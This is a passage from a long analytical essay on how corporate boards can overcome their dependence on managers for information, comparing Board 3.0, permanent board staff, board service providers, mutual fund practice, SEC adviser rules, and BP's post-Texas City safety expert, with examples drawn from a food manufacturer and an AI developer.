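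If its analysts had wanted to know whether customers needed eight products each, access to individual account records would have let them count how many new accounts were never used, since people who want a bank account usually put money in it. They could also have checked whether the unused accounts were concentrated at certain branches or opened just before sales deadlines. Doubt that the strategy was working as well as managers claimed would have been enough reason to run these checks, even without any suspicion of fraud. A director who saw only the average number of products per customer could not have seen these patterns, which is the same problem the food manufacturer's committee had with its average hygiene score.

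But the committee might not have looked very hard, because its members would have held a lot of stock and strong sales figures probably helped the share price. Complaints from customers and reports of staff misconduct would normally have gone to the compliance committees, which would have had no analysts under this plan. The analysts could also easily have missed the problem if they had worked from managers' summaries instead of the account records. So the model would have improved the bank's chance of discovering the false accounts only if the committee could see the underlying data and chose to question a strategy that seemed to be succeeding.

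### Leaving compliance to the other directors

Gilson and Gordon's summary of *Board 3.0* recommends the model for complex businesses, such as banks, where "the costs of business or regulatory failure are profound." But the model leaves regulatory matters to the ordinary directors, whom they consider thinly informed and under-resourced. At the food manufacturer, analysts would study the new production process, but the directors responsible for hygiene would still rely on their 200-page pack.

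This division could make safety oversight worse. At an AI developer, deciding when to release a model involves both strategy and safety. The strategy committee might have a detailed analysis of how a delay would hurt the business, while the committee responsible for safety has only the company's summary of its tests. The board would then know much more about the harm from waiting than about the danger of going ahead.

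A company could avoid this by giving the safety committee its own analysts and the same access to records. The analytic office need not be limited to strategy. The recruitment and pay would be harder to adapt. A mid-career investor who wants a reputation for raising a company's value may know little about hygiene or model testing, and large stock awards could discourage her from recommending an expensive delay.

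### Adoption and criticism since 2019

No public company appears to have adopted the full model. Columbia Law School's Millstein Center and the European Corporate Governance Institute held a conference on it in May 2021, and the speakers in the closing session named no company that had done so. *Private Equity* (2021), in the *Journal of Applied Corporate Finance*, records their discussion. Several thought that many boards had already reached "2.75." Gordon found this plausible, since former private equity partners were joining public company boards, and suggested that someone study the trend. But he argued that activists would not win so often if institutions trusted boards to judge strategy.

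The law professor Edward Rock described the closest example. In 2014 the investment firm Trian bought 2.5% of the bank BNY Mellon for $1.05 billion, and one of its partners, Ed Garden, later joined the board. A year or two after that, a hedge fund called Marcato demanded that the bank dismiss its chief executive. Trian replied that it knew the company well, had a lot of its own money at stake and thought the current strategy was right. Marcato failed to win over the other large shareholders.

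Garden had what Gilson and Gordon want directors to have, including analysts at Trian who could study the bank for him. His case suggests that institutions will listen to such a director, but it does not show that his judgment was correct or that he would have noticed misconduct. Rock also pointed out that few investors work this way, and that those who do need companies with a lot of room for improvement and managers willing to cooperate. He doubted that an ordinary outside director would become another Garden just because the company let him hire consultants.

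Stephen Fraidin, a lawyer who had helped to launch Pershing Square Tontine Holdings, offered it as another example. The listed company's only purpose was to find and merge with another business. Fraidin said its directors were experienced dealmakers whose pay gave them strong reasons to do well. But the company had no large business of its own to oversee, so its example doesn't show whether such directors would discover problems inside one.

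Nobody seems to have restated the proposal or criticized it at length between 2024 and 2026. The most relevant recent work is *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026), which draws on interviews with directors and a review of the many rules that require boards to oversee particular subjects, such as data security and climate risk. *Board Overload* concludes that boards are now limited mainly by how much their members can discuss together. The list of subjects has grown, while the size of boards and the number of times they meet, about eight a year, haven't changed much.

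If this is right, analysts could help a few directors understand a difficult subject, but they could not give the whole board more time to discuss it. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that a new committee ensures somebody pays attention to a subject, but the full board still has to decide which committees' concerns to take up. At the software company SolarWinds, the responsible committee went more than two years before a major breach without bringing its cybersecurity concerns to the full board.

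Gilson and Gordon could reply that others already help choose what an overloaded board discusses. *Board Overload* says that boards leave much of this choice to senior managers, the general counsel and outside advisers. Analysts who worked for the directors could choose the topics without protecting managers' interests. The board would have no more time, but it might spend less of it on subjects that managers preferred.

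The ordinary directors might also defer too much to their better-informed colleagues. In *Specialist Directors*, Shapira and Nili (2023) warned of this "authority bias" when boards recruit experts in narrow fields. The risk could be greater under Board 3.0, because the new directors would have a staff as well as expertise. If the new directors misjudged a strategy, the others would have little basis for disagreeing.

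Software might eventually do some of the analysts' work more cheaply. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, a paper in a Stanford series, argues that AI tools will narrow the information gap between directors and managers by letting directors search for information themselves. Shapira and colleagues doubt that such tools can solve the overload problem on their own. The tools would also be limited to records the company made available, so managers who controlled access could still hide a problem from directors.

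## A permanent staff for the existing board

Board 3.0's analysts would serve a handful of new, highly paid directors. An older idea is to keep the existing board and give its part-time directors their own staff. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, proposed this in 1972, when he was an outside director of the airline TWA. He wanted the outside directors to have experts and staff who answered to them rather than to the airline's managers. TWA did not agree, and he left the board.

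Other companies did not take up the idea either, although they accepted many other reforms. Audit committees spread quickly in the 1970s, but they got most of their information from the company's finance department and its auditor. More than fifty years after Goldberg resigned, outside directors still typically have no staff.

### The board suite

*Captured Boards*, by the law professors Nili and Kastiel (2017), attributes information capture to four causes, according to a summary on LexBlog. Outside directors usually have no direct access to the company's records. They receive more material than they have the means to analyze. Most have general business skills but know little about the company's industry, which can take years on the board to learn. Directors who are short of information are also more prone to groupthink, which makes them rely on managers even more.

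Ann Mulé and Charles Elson warned in 2014 of a "management knowledge-captured board," according to the Weinberg Center's *A Thought Leader on Board Composition*. Like Pozen, they stressed industry expertise. But expertise deals with only part of the problem, because an expert who sees only the managers' 200-page pack still has no access to the records behind it.

A few boards already have a better-informed member, whom Nili and Kastiel call a "super director." An activist investor nominates this director, who can use the investor's analysts to study the company and share the results with the rest of the board. Ed Garden, who joined BNY Mellon's board with support from Trian's analysts, fits this description.

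Nili and Kastiel don't think companies can rely on super directors. Activists never target most companies. At the companies they do target, the super director usually leaves after a few years, and the company loses the analysts' knowledge too. The company may refuse to show her some records, or forbid her to share them with the investor's staff, because the investor's interests conflict with its own. The investor may also want a quick profit.

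One alternative is a "board suite," a permanent office that belongs to the board. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Paper Explores Use of "Super Directors" to Improve Board Access to Information* (2017) says the office would collect information independently and pass it to the directors. Its full-time staff would ask managers for information between meetings, summarize it and judge whether it was complete. They would remember what managers had told the board in earlier years, even after the directors who heard it had retired. They could also take over some of the board's contact with large shareholders, especially when the questions were mainly about data.

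At the food manufacturer, the staff would see that the board pack gave a single hygiene figure for twelve plants and ask for each plant's figure before the meeting. If managers left hygiene out of the pack, the staff could compare the pack with last quarter's and notice the omission. A diligent committee member could do the same, but she would have to fit the work into her five or six hours a week.

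Five full-time employees would work about 10,000 hours a year, more than three times the combined hours of ten part-time directors. At $250,000 each, they would cost $1.25 million a year, compared with the roughly $3.4 million an S&P 500 company already pays ten directors. That expense is small for a large company, though LexBlog lists it as one of the plan's main drawbacks, along with the difficulty of putting the plan into practice.

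The harder problem is access, because a staff that can only ask managers for documents will catch careless omissions, but a manager who wants to hide something can hand over an incomplete file. The food manufacturer's staff would be much harder to mislead if they could open the laboratory's own records or visit a plant. The directors would also have to control the staff's careers, because a board suite that answered to the corporate secretary would soon resemble the secretary's office.

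Unlike Board 3.0's analysts, a board suite could work on any subject, including the compliance matters that Gilson and Gordon leave to the ordinary directors. But it would not change those directors' motives. A director who wants to avoid a quarrel with the chief executive could ignore even a good memo from the staff, although a written warning would make it harder for her to claim later that she hadn't known about the problem.

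### Hiring a firm to act as the board

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, whose plan Gilson and Gordon rejected, would go much further. In *Boards-R-Us* (2013), a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they trace managers' power over boards mainly to individual directors' weakness and lack of information. They compare the usual board to a loose group of sole proprietors, each selling the company a little time. They want companies to be able to hire instead a single firm, which they call a board service provider. *Board Service Providers* (Bainbridge and Henderson, 2018) explains that the provider could be a partnership, a corporation or some other business.

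Bainbridge and Henderson's case, as an *Economist* article republished by CFO puts it, is that no company would buy legal services from people who could spare only a few hours a month. A provider would supply all the directors, along with the expertise of its other employees. It could train its people, process large amounts of information and spread the cost over many clients. The food manufacturer's provider might send a microbiologist to examine the hygiene figures and an accountant to examine a proposed merger, and both could compare their findings with those from other companies. Bainbridge and Henderson also expect providers to be more accountable to markets and courts than individual directors are; a provider that missed a scandal at one client, for example, might lose the others.

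State law prevents companies from serving as directors. Delaware requires directors to be "natural persons," meaning human beings, and California and Nevada have similar rules, according to California Corporate & Securities Law (2014). Henderson wants Delaware to abolish its rule so that companies could change their charters to allow a provider. Existing boards could continue unchanged. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Replacing the Board*, he tells people who dislike the idea of a company as a director that a provider would also consist of human beings, who could cooperate in ways that today's directors can't. He adds that nobody is defending the rule.

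The *Economist* article raises several objections. A company might lose the advice of real outsiders with original ideas, and professional monitors might be too cautious about strategy. Two competitors might hire the same provider. Large shareholders might lose the chance to nominate directors. The article suggests letting the provider fill a majority of the seats and reserving the rest for other people, which would help preserve outside advice and large shareholders' chance to nominate directors.

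Hiring one provider to fill most or all of a board's seats would not resolve Gilson and Gordon's worry that managers would pick the provider, which would then want to please them. The danger may be greater than with a board suite, because a single contract would cover those seats. If separate directors each depend on the chief executive's goodwill, one of them may still speak up, but a provider's partners could tell their colleagues on the board not to.

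### Mutual fund directors with their own staff

American mutual funds have the longest experience with board staff. A mutual fund pools savers' money and has a board of directors or trustees but no employees, as the Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* explains. A management company, called the fund's adviser, runs the fund and charges it a fee. The board must approve the adviser's contract, including the fee, each year, so the directors have to bargain with the company that supplies most of their information.

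In 2003, investigations found that some fund advisers had let favored traders profit at the expense of other investors. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer (2004), told a Senate subcommittee that there was now "widespread recognition" that fund directors needed staff and resources. But according to Investment Executive's *As fund scandals mount boards feel the heat*, Fidelity's leading independent trustee said, "We rely on the Fidelity staff for the data we get," and thought this worked well.

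In *Investment Company Governance* (2004), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote that an adviser's "monopoly over information about the fund" often let it dominate the board. The SEC adopted new conditions for funds that wanted to use any of ten common exemptions, which allow transactions the law would otherwise forbid because the adviser has a conflict of interest. At least 75% of a fund's directors had to be independent, including the chair. The independent directors had to meet without the adviser's people at least once a quarter, and the board had to review its own performance every year. The fund also had to authorize its independent directors to hire employees, advisers and experts.

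This last condition did not require directors to hire anyone. The SEC's staff expected it to cost nothing, because most boards already had this power under state law, though it may have made directors more confident about using it.

The US Chamber of Commerce challenged the rules in court. After a first ruling in June 2005, the SEC reaffirmed the rules in *Investment Company Governance* (2005). In April 2006 a federal appeals court struck down the 75% and independent-chair requirements because the SEC had relied on material without giving the public a chance to comment on it. The court left the other conditions in place. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance Technical Amendments* (2026) removed the two requirements from the published rule. Funds that use the exemptions now need only a simple majority of independent directors, but they must still authorize those directors to hire employees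 and experts.

Many funds adopted the stricter standards anyway. More than 90% of fund groups have boards that are at least 75% independent, according to the Independent Directors Council, and 88% of boards have an independent chair or lead director. The court's decision therefore probably had less effect than it might have.

### What the staff do, and what happened to fees

The funds run by American Express had one of the oldest arrangements of this kind. They hired a separate company, Board Services Corporation, to support their independent directors. Its president, Leslie Ogg (2004), told the SEC that the funds had met the 75% standard for 40 years. Their independent directors met alone before board meetings and hired lawyers who did not represent investment managers. Each year, board committees reviewed four reports and other material on the funds' contracts for services such as selling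 the funds' shares and looking after their assets.

Ogg thought even these directors could miss something important. The law required advisers to answer directors' questions, but a board can't ask about a business practice it doesn't know about. The directors wanted Congress to make advisers volunteer the relevant information. Ogg also wanted the SEC's inspectors to share everything they learned with independent directors. Ogg's testimony is useful because Ogg headed a board's own office and had reason to praise what such an office could do.

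The funds later took the name RiverSource. Their chairman, Arne Carlson (2006), wrote that their contract required the adviser to supply whatever information the boards reasonably needed to evaluate its work, whether or not they had asked for it. The adviser's senior managers also had to certify each year that they had told the directors about any business practices that might conflict with shareholders' interests. An ordinary company could similarly require its executives to certify to the board that they have passed on every serious warning. An executive might still lie, but could no longer use the excuse that the board hadn't asked.

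Carlson also reports that the independent directors insisted on tying the funds' fees to those of similar funds, with a cap if they went too high. He estimated that this would save the funds at least $5 million or $6 million that year. In a separate dispute, the directors got several million dollars more than the adviser had first proposed. Both efforts required comparing fees and checking the adviser's calculations, which a permanent office is well placed to do. But Carlson credits the independent chair and the large majority of independent directors, not the staff.

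The trustees of Putnam's funds also have an independent administrative staff and choose their own auditors and lawyers, according to Putnam's *Trustees and fund performance*. Neither Putnam nor Ogg gives the number of staff. John Hill, who chaired the trustees, wrote on behalf of Putnam Funds (2006) that the board had taken "millions of dollars" out of the adviser's revenues over six years. He too attributed this to having an independent chair, who could define the issues and set priorities.

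Spitzer's testimony makes that achievement look modest. He found that in 2002, two years after Hill became chair, Putnam's mutual fund investors paid 40% more for investment advice than its institutional clients did, a difference of $290 million that year. Spitzer was making a case against the fund industry, and its trade association disputed the general claim that fund investors overpay. But unless Hill's "millions" meant hundreds of millions, the board had recovered only a small part of the gap Spitzer described.

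At a third group of funds, run by Alliance Capital, fees fell because of a settlement with Spitzer, not because of board staff. The settlement required Alliance to cut its fees by 20% for five years from January 2004, a reduction he valued at $350 million. Alliance's settlements also called for the funds' boards to add a senior officer and any staff they needed to help them oversee compliance and conflicts of interest, according to a filing by AllianceBernstein, as the company was later named.

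AllianceBernstein's *Tax Aware Fixed Income Continuance Disclosure* describes some of that officer's work. The funds had agreed to reimburse the adviser for some clerical and accounting services, and the officer hired a consultant to review how the adviser calculated the bill. Part-time directors rarely have time to arrange this kind of check. The disclosure refers to the officer as the funds' "former" senior officer, so the boards may not have kept the post after pressure from regulators eased.

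The cases show that a board can keep its own office for many years and still work with the company it oversees, but not how much the office saves investors. Nobody appears to have compared fees at funds whose directors have a staff with fees at similar funds whose directors don't. Even with a careful comparison, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the staff, because boards that hire staff also tend to have independent chairs and large independent majorities.

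Fund directors also have an easier task than most directors. Funds publish their fees, so a small staff can check whether an adviser charges more than its competitors without relying on the adviser. Food manufacturers do not publish hygiene results for each plant, and a safety staff at an AI developer would have few outside figures to compare with the company's own tests. That staff would have to do more of the testing itself, or at least be able to inspect the testers' work.

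## Advisers hired by the board: what the law already allows

A board without its own staff can still hire advisers. If it suspects fraud, it can engage a forensic accountant, and if it is selling the company, it can engage its own bankers and lawyers. The company pays only for the work it needs, and the board gets specialist skills that a permanent staff of five might lack. These advantages support the argument that boards need no new structure.

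Martin Lipton, a prominent corporate lawyer, took roughly this position in March 2004. He wanted boards to use outside advisers "only when there is a real conflict or real need for special expertise" and otherwise to keep relying on the company's general counsel and chief financial officer. He also urged boards not to set up a special committee for almost every whistleblower's complaint, because such investigations are disruptive.

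Two US federal rules guarantee that the board committees responsible for the accounts and for executive pay can hire advisers at the company's expense. The rules do not cover other committees. Delaware law also protects directors who rely on experts.

### Audit committees

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires audit committees to consist only of independent directors. It also authorizes each committee to hire independent counsel and other advisers, and requires the company to pay for them.

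Congress told the SEC to write a rule, and the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* directed the stock exchanges not to list companies that fail to meet its requirements. A company that breaks the rule gets a chance to correct the problem before it loses its listing. Most listed American companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or by October 31, 2004, whichever came first.

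Under Rule 10A-3, the audit committee decides which advisers it needs to carry out its duties, and the company must provide appropriate funding "as determined by the audit committee" (*Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations).

Funding matters as much as the authority to hire. Suppose the food manufacturer's audit committee suspects that the finance department has overstated the value of unsold stock, and wants to spend $300,000 on its own accountants. If the committee needed the chief financial officer's approval, the person it wanted to investigate could stop the investigation. Under the rule, the committee sets the budget itself, and the company must pay for the advisers and the committee's ordinary administrative expenses.

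Rule 10A-3 also gives the committee ways to get information that managers have not filtered. The outside auditor reports directly to the committee, which hires the auditor, sets its fee and resolves its disagreements with managers over financial reporting. The committee must also set up a way for employees to report concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The rule does not require such a channel for other subjects, so it would not help a plant worker who wanted to tell the directors about listeria.

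The audit committee's duties limit what it can hire advisers to do. According to Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide* (2024), companies expect the committee to monitor the financial statements, internal controls, the outside auditor and the internal audit department, among other things. These duties have little to do with microbiology or the testing of AI models.

A board could try to extend the rule to safety by making its audit committee responsible for safety as well. Rule 10A-3 doesn't define the committee's "duties," so the committee could argue that it may hire a microbiologist at the company's expense. But audit committees already meet more often than other committees. Their members also tend to know accounting, and might not know which microbiologist to hire or what to ask.

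### Compensation committees

Congress made a similar arrangement for executive pay in section 952 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which the SEC implemented in Rule 10C-1. The rule, reproduced in Deloitte's *Requirements Under Section 10C*, lets a compensation committee hire a pay consultant, lawyer or other adviser "in its sole discretion" and requires the company to pay reasonable fees. The committee sets the fee and oversees the work, but it does not have to follow the advice.

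Rule 10C-1 also makes the committee think about whether an adviser is independent, which Rule 10A-3 does not do in any detail. Before it chooses an adviser, the committee must consider six factors:

- other services that the adviser's firm provides to the company
- the company's fees as a share of the firm's total revenue
- the firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest
- any business or personal relationship between the adviser and a member of the committee
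- any shares in the company that the adviser owns
- any business or personal relationship that the adviser or the firm has with one of the company's executive officers

The SEC added the last factor itself. The law firm Day Pitney gives the examples of an adviser who is the chief executive's relative or business partner. It also stresses that the committee only has to consider the factors, and can then hire an adviser who is not independent.

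Suppose a consultant charges the food manufacturer's compensation committee $200,000 for advice on the chief executive's pay, while her firm earns $3 million a year from running the company's pension plan. The managers who award the pension contract may be the people whose pay she is judging. The committee must take this into account, but it may still hire her if it decides that her experience matters more. Researchers have studied whether consultants with such ties recommend higher pay.

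### No guarantee for safety committees

Neither rule mentions risk or safety committees, and no other general rule appears to give them the same guarantee. A company can still give such a committee advisers and a budget, and most boards can authorize this under state law. A safety committee therefore has to rely on its charter or the rest of the board for the advisers and budget that the law guarantees to an audit committee.

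Suppose the food manufacturer's hygiene committee wants to pay an outside laboratory $400,000 to test all twelve plants. If its charter gives it no budget, it must ask the full board, where the chief executive can argue that the tests would repeat work the company has already done. The other directors have seen only the 98% average and might well agree. An audit committee would not need the board's approval to spend the same amount on accountants.

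The SEC's condition for mutual funds is closer to what a safety committee would need because it is not limited to one subject, but it does not apply to ordinary companies.

A committee's advisers need access as well as a guaranteed budget, but neither federal rule gives them the right to see the company's records or enter its buildings. The lack of access matters less for accounting, because an outside auditor who can't check the figures can refuse to approve the accounts, and investors will notice. But if managers kept the laboratory's staff out of a plant, the laboratory could only report this to the committee, which would have to persuade the board to intervene.

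### Which rules apply to Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Rule 10C-1 defines a controlled company as one where one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes in director elections. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

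Rule 10A-3 does not exempt controlled companies, so Anthropic's audit committee must have the authority to hire advisers, and Anthropic must pay for them. A newly listed company gets extra time to make its audit committee fully independent. At least one member must meet the independence tests from the start, a majority after 90 days, and all members after a year. This grace period does not delay the committee's power to hire advisers.

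Rule 10C-1 exempts controlled companies from all of its requirements, as the law firm Cooley notes in *SEC Adopts New Rules Requiring Revised Listing Standards for Compensation Committees*. Federal law therefore doesn't guarantee Anthropic's directors independent advice on executive pay. That could matter if they wanted to tie executives' bonuses to safety, but Anthropic can voluntarily give them the same powers the rule would.

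The federal rules don't guarantee a safety committee advisers at any listed company, whether or not it is a controlled company. Members of Anthropic's audit committee who doubted how the company recorded its revenue could hire accountants, and the company would have to pay them. But if they doubted a test of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, their right to hire an engineer to repeat it would depend on Anthropic's own documents and on the rest of the board.

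The extent of the board's authority over such decisions is also unclear. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law school program director at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board.

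Neither federal rule applies to developers without listed shares. Their directors' powers come only from state law, the company's own documents and any agreements with regulators.

### Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts

Delaware law encourages directors to take advice. Under section 141(e) of its corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they reasonably rely on an expert in good faith. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), they must also believe that the advice falls within the expert's professional competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) argues that even directors with a personal interest in a transaction should have this defense.

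The protection can end a lawsuit early. When a shareholder challenged the merger of a company called DAVA, a Delaware court ruled for the directors without a trial, partly because the undisputed record showed that they had reasonably relied on advice in good faith. But directors may not always be "fully protected". Skadden (2014) warned that the way the Delaware Court of Chancery described the section in its *Rural Metro* decision left a gap in the protection of even conscientious directors.

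Section 141(e) gives directors little extra reason to hire their own experts, because it also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. A member of the hygiene committee who accepts the managers' 98% figure has much the same protection as one who pays a laboratory to check it. The section also doesn't require directors to choose the expert. Managers could pick a reputable laboratory and suggest which plants to visit, and directors who relied on its report in good faith could still claim the protection.

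An expert's report can increase a director's legal risk. Directors who read a laboratory's warning about listeria and did nothing would be much more exposed to a Caremark claim than directors who never received a warning. This gives directors a strong reason to act on a warning, but it also gives a nervous director a reason not to commission the report.

### Should independent directors have their own lawyer?

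In 2004, as companies were adjusting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, lawyers debated whether independent directors should have a permanent adviser. Hazard and Rock (2004), in *A New Player in the Boardroom*, observed that over the previous thirty years independent directors had occasionally hired their own lawyers, who left when a particular task was finished. The directors hired them when shareholders sued on the company's behalf, when a parent company or the managers wanted to buy the business, and when someone had to investigate misconduct.

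Hazard and Rock predicted that this would change. The new laws and listing rules gave independent directors, especially those on audit committees, so many more duties that they expected these directors to increasingly want ongoing advice from a lawyer. They called this lawyer the Independent Directors' Counsel and examined the role's advantages and disadvantages.

E. Norman Veasey, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in the same year against making separate, continuing counsel a general practice. Lipton also advised continuing to rely on the general counsel, although he accepted outside advisers where there was a real conflict. So the disagreement was mainly about ordinary times, when no buyout or scandal has set the directors against the managers.

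If the board's own lawyer attended every meeting, she would remember what managers told the board last year and notice if their account changed. Directors would also find it easier to ask for her help. If they call her only in an emergency, the call signals that they distrust the managers, so they may put it off. But the company would be paying for a second lawyer at meetings its general counsel already attends. The general counsel might also become more guarded with directors who bring their own lawyer to routine meetings, and the board would then learn less from the person who knows most about the company's legal problems.

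Permanent counsel would have some of the advantages of a board suite at lower cost, but her expertise would be in law. She could tell the hygiene committee that it was entitled to see each plant's results and might be liable if it ignored them, but someone else would have to judge whether the tests were any good.

### BP's independent safety expert

The board of the oil company BP went further than most and hired a technical expert to follow the company's safety work for years. On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. The board could have commissioned an independent safety review after either of two fatal accidents at the refinery in 2004. It commissioned one only after the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, issued an urgent recommendation in August 2005.

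James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the 11-member review panel. Its members included Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor known for her work on the safety of complex systems. BP agreed to pay for the panel, to let it hire its own staff, lawyers and consultants, and to give it broad access to documents and information. Rule 10A-3 guarantees an audit committee money but not this kind of access.

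The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks, rather than accidents such as falls. The Independent reported that the panel also found BP had not established trust and openness between managers and workers at Texas City and two other refineries. Directors would be unlikely to learn this from papers the managers had written.

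In the ninth of its ten recommendations, the panel asked the board to monitor the refineries' safety and to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. The monitor would report every year on BP's progress in carrying out the recommendations, and the board would publish its own yearly account of that progress and of the company's process safety. The Chemical Safety Board separately called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

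BP agreed to adopt the whole report. In May 2007 its board appointed L. Duane Wilson, one of the panel's members, as the independent expert, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). The appointment had several strengths of a board staff. The directors chose him, he had a technical job, and he would stay long enough to compare one year with the next. He also already knew what the panel had learned about the refineries.

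However, Wilson's task was narrower than the panel's. The panel had looked for whatever was wrong with safety at the refineries, while Wilson was to report to the board on BP's progress with a list of remedies. He had also helped write that list, so he had good reason to press managers to finish it but less reason to ask whether it had left anything out.

On April 20, 2010, three years into Wilson's work, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. It killed 11 people and led to one of the largest oil spills in history. Wilson's remit did not include offshore drilling. BP's board had hired him to monitor the panel's recommendations, which were for refineries because the Chemical Safety Board had asked for a review of BP's refineries after the explosion at Texas City.

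The case shows a weakness in hiring help only when the board sees a need for it. BP's directors knew they needed an expert on refineries because a refinery had exploded, but no comparable event had prompted them to hire one on drilling. The disaster does not show that Wilson did his job badly, and a wider remit might not have prevented it, because an expert who reported once a year could easily have missed a problem at a single well.

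A permanent board staff might have made the same mistake, since directors worried about another Texas City would probably have sent it to the refineries first. But a staff responsible for the whole company could have started asking about drilling before an accident on a rig, without the board having to appoint anyone new.

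## The case against full-time and staffed boards

Opponents of these remedies need only show that directors with more time, staff and information would do more harm than good, which could be true even if part-time directors are poorly informed. The worry that managers will confide less in a tougher board applies to all four remedies. The worry that the board will become a second management applies mainly to Board 3.0 and a board staff, and the problem of living on directors' fees affects only professional directors.

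### A second management

At Gilson and Gordon's 2021 conference on Board 3.0, Edward Rock restated an old objection to Arthur Goldberg's plan for a staffed board. An outside director with a staff may become an insider, leaving the company with two groups doing the executives' job. Or she may become a rival center of power, making it unclear who runs the company.

Suppose the food manufacturer's board staff think one plant cleans its machines too rarely and mention this to the plant's manager. She knows the staff report to the people who can dismiss the chief executive, so she changes the cleaning schedule, and output falls. When the head of operations asks why, she says the board wanted the change, although no director has heard of it. If the new schedule later causes an accident, the manager, the staff and the directors can all blame one another.

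Two speakers with long careers in private equity, the industry Board 3.0 is modeled on, described similar problems. Yvonne Hao had watched private equity directors distract and demoralize executives by micromanaging them. Brian Murphy recalled board meetings where too many people offered too many ideas, and the managers thanked them and then carried on as before.

Sandra Wijnberg, who chaired the audit committees of two public companies, thought directors could avoid this by keeping their "eyes on but hands off." She thought knowing more would help them ask better questions and act sooner when they had to. On some of her boards, directors already met promising junior managers without top executives present.

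A company could let board staff inspect, ask questions and report, but never give instructions. Internal audit departments already work roughly this way. They check the company's controls and report to the audit committee, while managers still run the business.

Under Board 3.0, it would be harder for the board to oversee the company without running it. A committee that spends all year studying strategy with ten analysts will form its own view of what the company should do, and managers may treat that view as an order. Board staff who only check whether the hygiene figures are true do not need a strategy of their own. Professional directors with 330 hours for each company, and advisers hired for one task, have too little time to run the company.

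Directors may also worry about liability for what their staff knew. After an outbreak, shareholders' lawyers might find six months of failed tests in a staff member's files and argue that the board had known. Since a Caremark claim requires bad faith, a file that no director had seen should not be enough to establish liability.

The lawyer Stephen Fraidin told the conference that other lawyers had greatly exaggerated the risk to directors. He said that none of the directors involved in the London Whale losses or the Wells Fargo scandal had ended up liable. Later that year Boeing's directors settled a claim over the two crashes of its 737 Max for $237 million, by far the largest settlement of its kind, according to Shapira and Nili. But the shareholders had accused the board of doing too little to monitor safety. In the 2026 case, the court dismissed the claim partly because the board had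 paid so much attention to the subject. Directors therefore face more legal risk from neglect than from having a staff, provided that they respond to the staff's warnings. They could protect themselves by having the staff put every serious finding in writing and by recording what the board decided to do about each one.

### Why managers might tell a tougher board less

Directors advise managers as well as monitoring them, and they can't give good advice on problems they haven't been told about. In 2007 the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira published a mathematical model of the conflict between monitoring and advising. In their model, the board chooses the company's project if its monitoring succeeds. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, with the board's advice.

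The chief executive knows things about the company's opportunities that the directors do not. If she shares this information, they can give her better advice, but they are also more likely to overrule her, and she values control. Independent directors monitor her more closely, so she has more to lose by being frank with them. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to managers.

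Suppose the food manufacturer's chief executive privately doubts the cost estimates for the new production process and is deciding whether to tell the board. The board's advice would be worth 10 points to her on average, while she would lose 30 points if the board took control of the project. Telling a friendly board raises the chance that it takes over by 20 percentage points, for an expected loss of 6 points. She would gain 4 points overall, so she tells the directors. Telling a tougher board raises the chance by 50 percentage points, for an expected loss of 15 points. She would lose 5 points overall, so she keeps quiet, and the tougher board knows less than the friendly one.

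Giving the tougher board a staff with a 60% chance of discovering the problem without her would not by itself make her franker. If the staff would discover it anyway, it makes no difference whether she speaks up, and if they would not, she still loses 5 points by speaking. But when she stays silent, the board now fails to learn of the problem only 40% of the time.

The board could also punish concealment, perhaps by cutting her bonus, so that she would lose 10 points if caught. Her expected loss from staying silent would then be 6 points, because the staff would catch her 60% of the time. Her expected loss from telling the board would be only 2 points, or 40% of 5, so she would tell it.

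This answer works only for information a staff can find. Hygiene results are in the laboratory's records whether or not the chief executive mentions them, but a private doubt about a forecast may not be written down anywhere. The model is therefore a stronger objection to Board 3.0, which needs managers' candid opinions about strategy, than to a staff that checks records. It is also an objection to Gilson and Kraakman's professional directors, who would be tougher on managers but would have no new way to discover what managers left out.

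Later models include more ways for boards to respond. Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, found that a chief executive's shareholding and the private benefits of her position have opposite effects on her willingness to share information. In the example, more stock would raise the value of good advice to her above 10 points, while more perks would raise her loss from losing control above 30. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a model that predicts friendlier boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage, and less friendly ones where directors can get information easily. A staff makes information easier to get, so under this model a company that gives its board a staff should also want a less friendly board.

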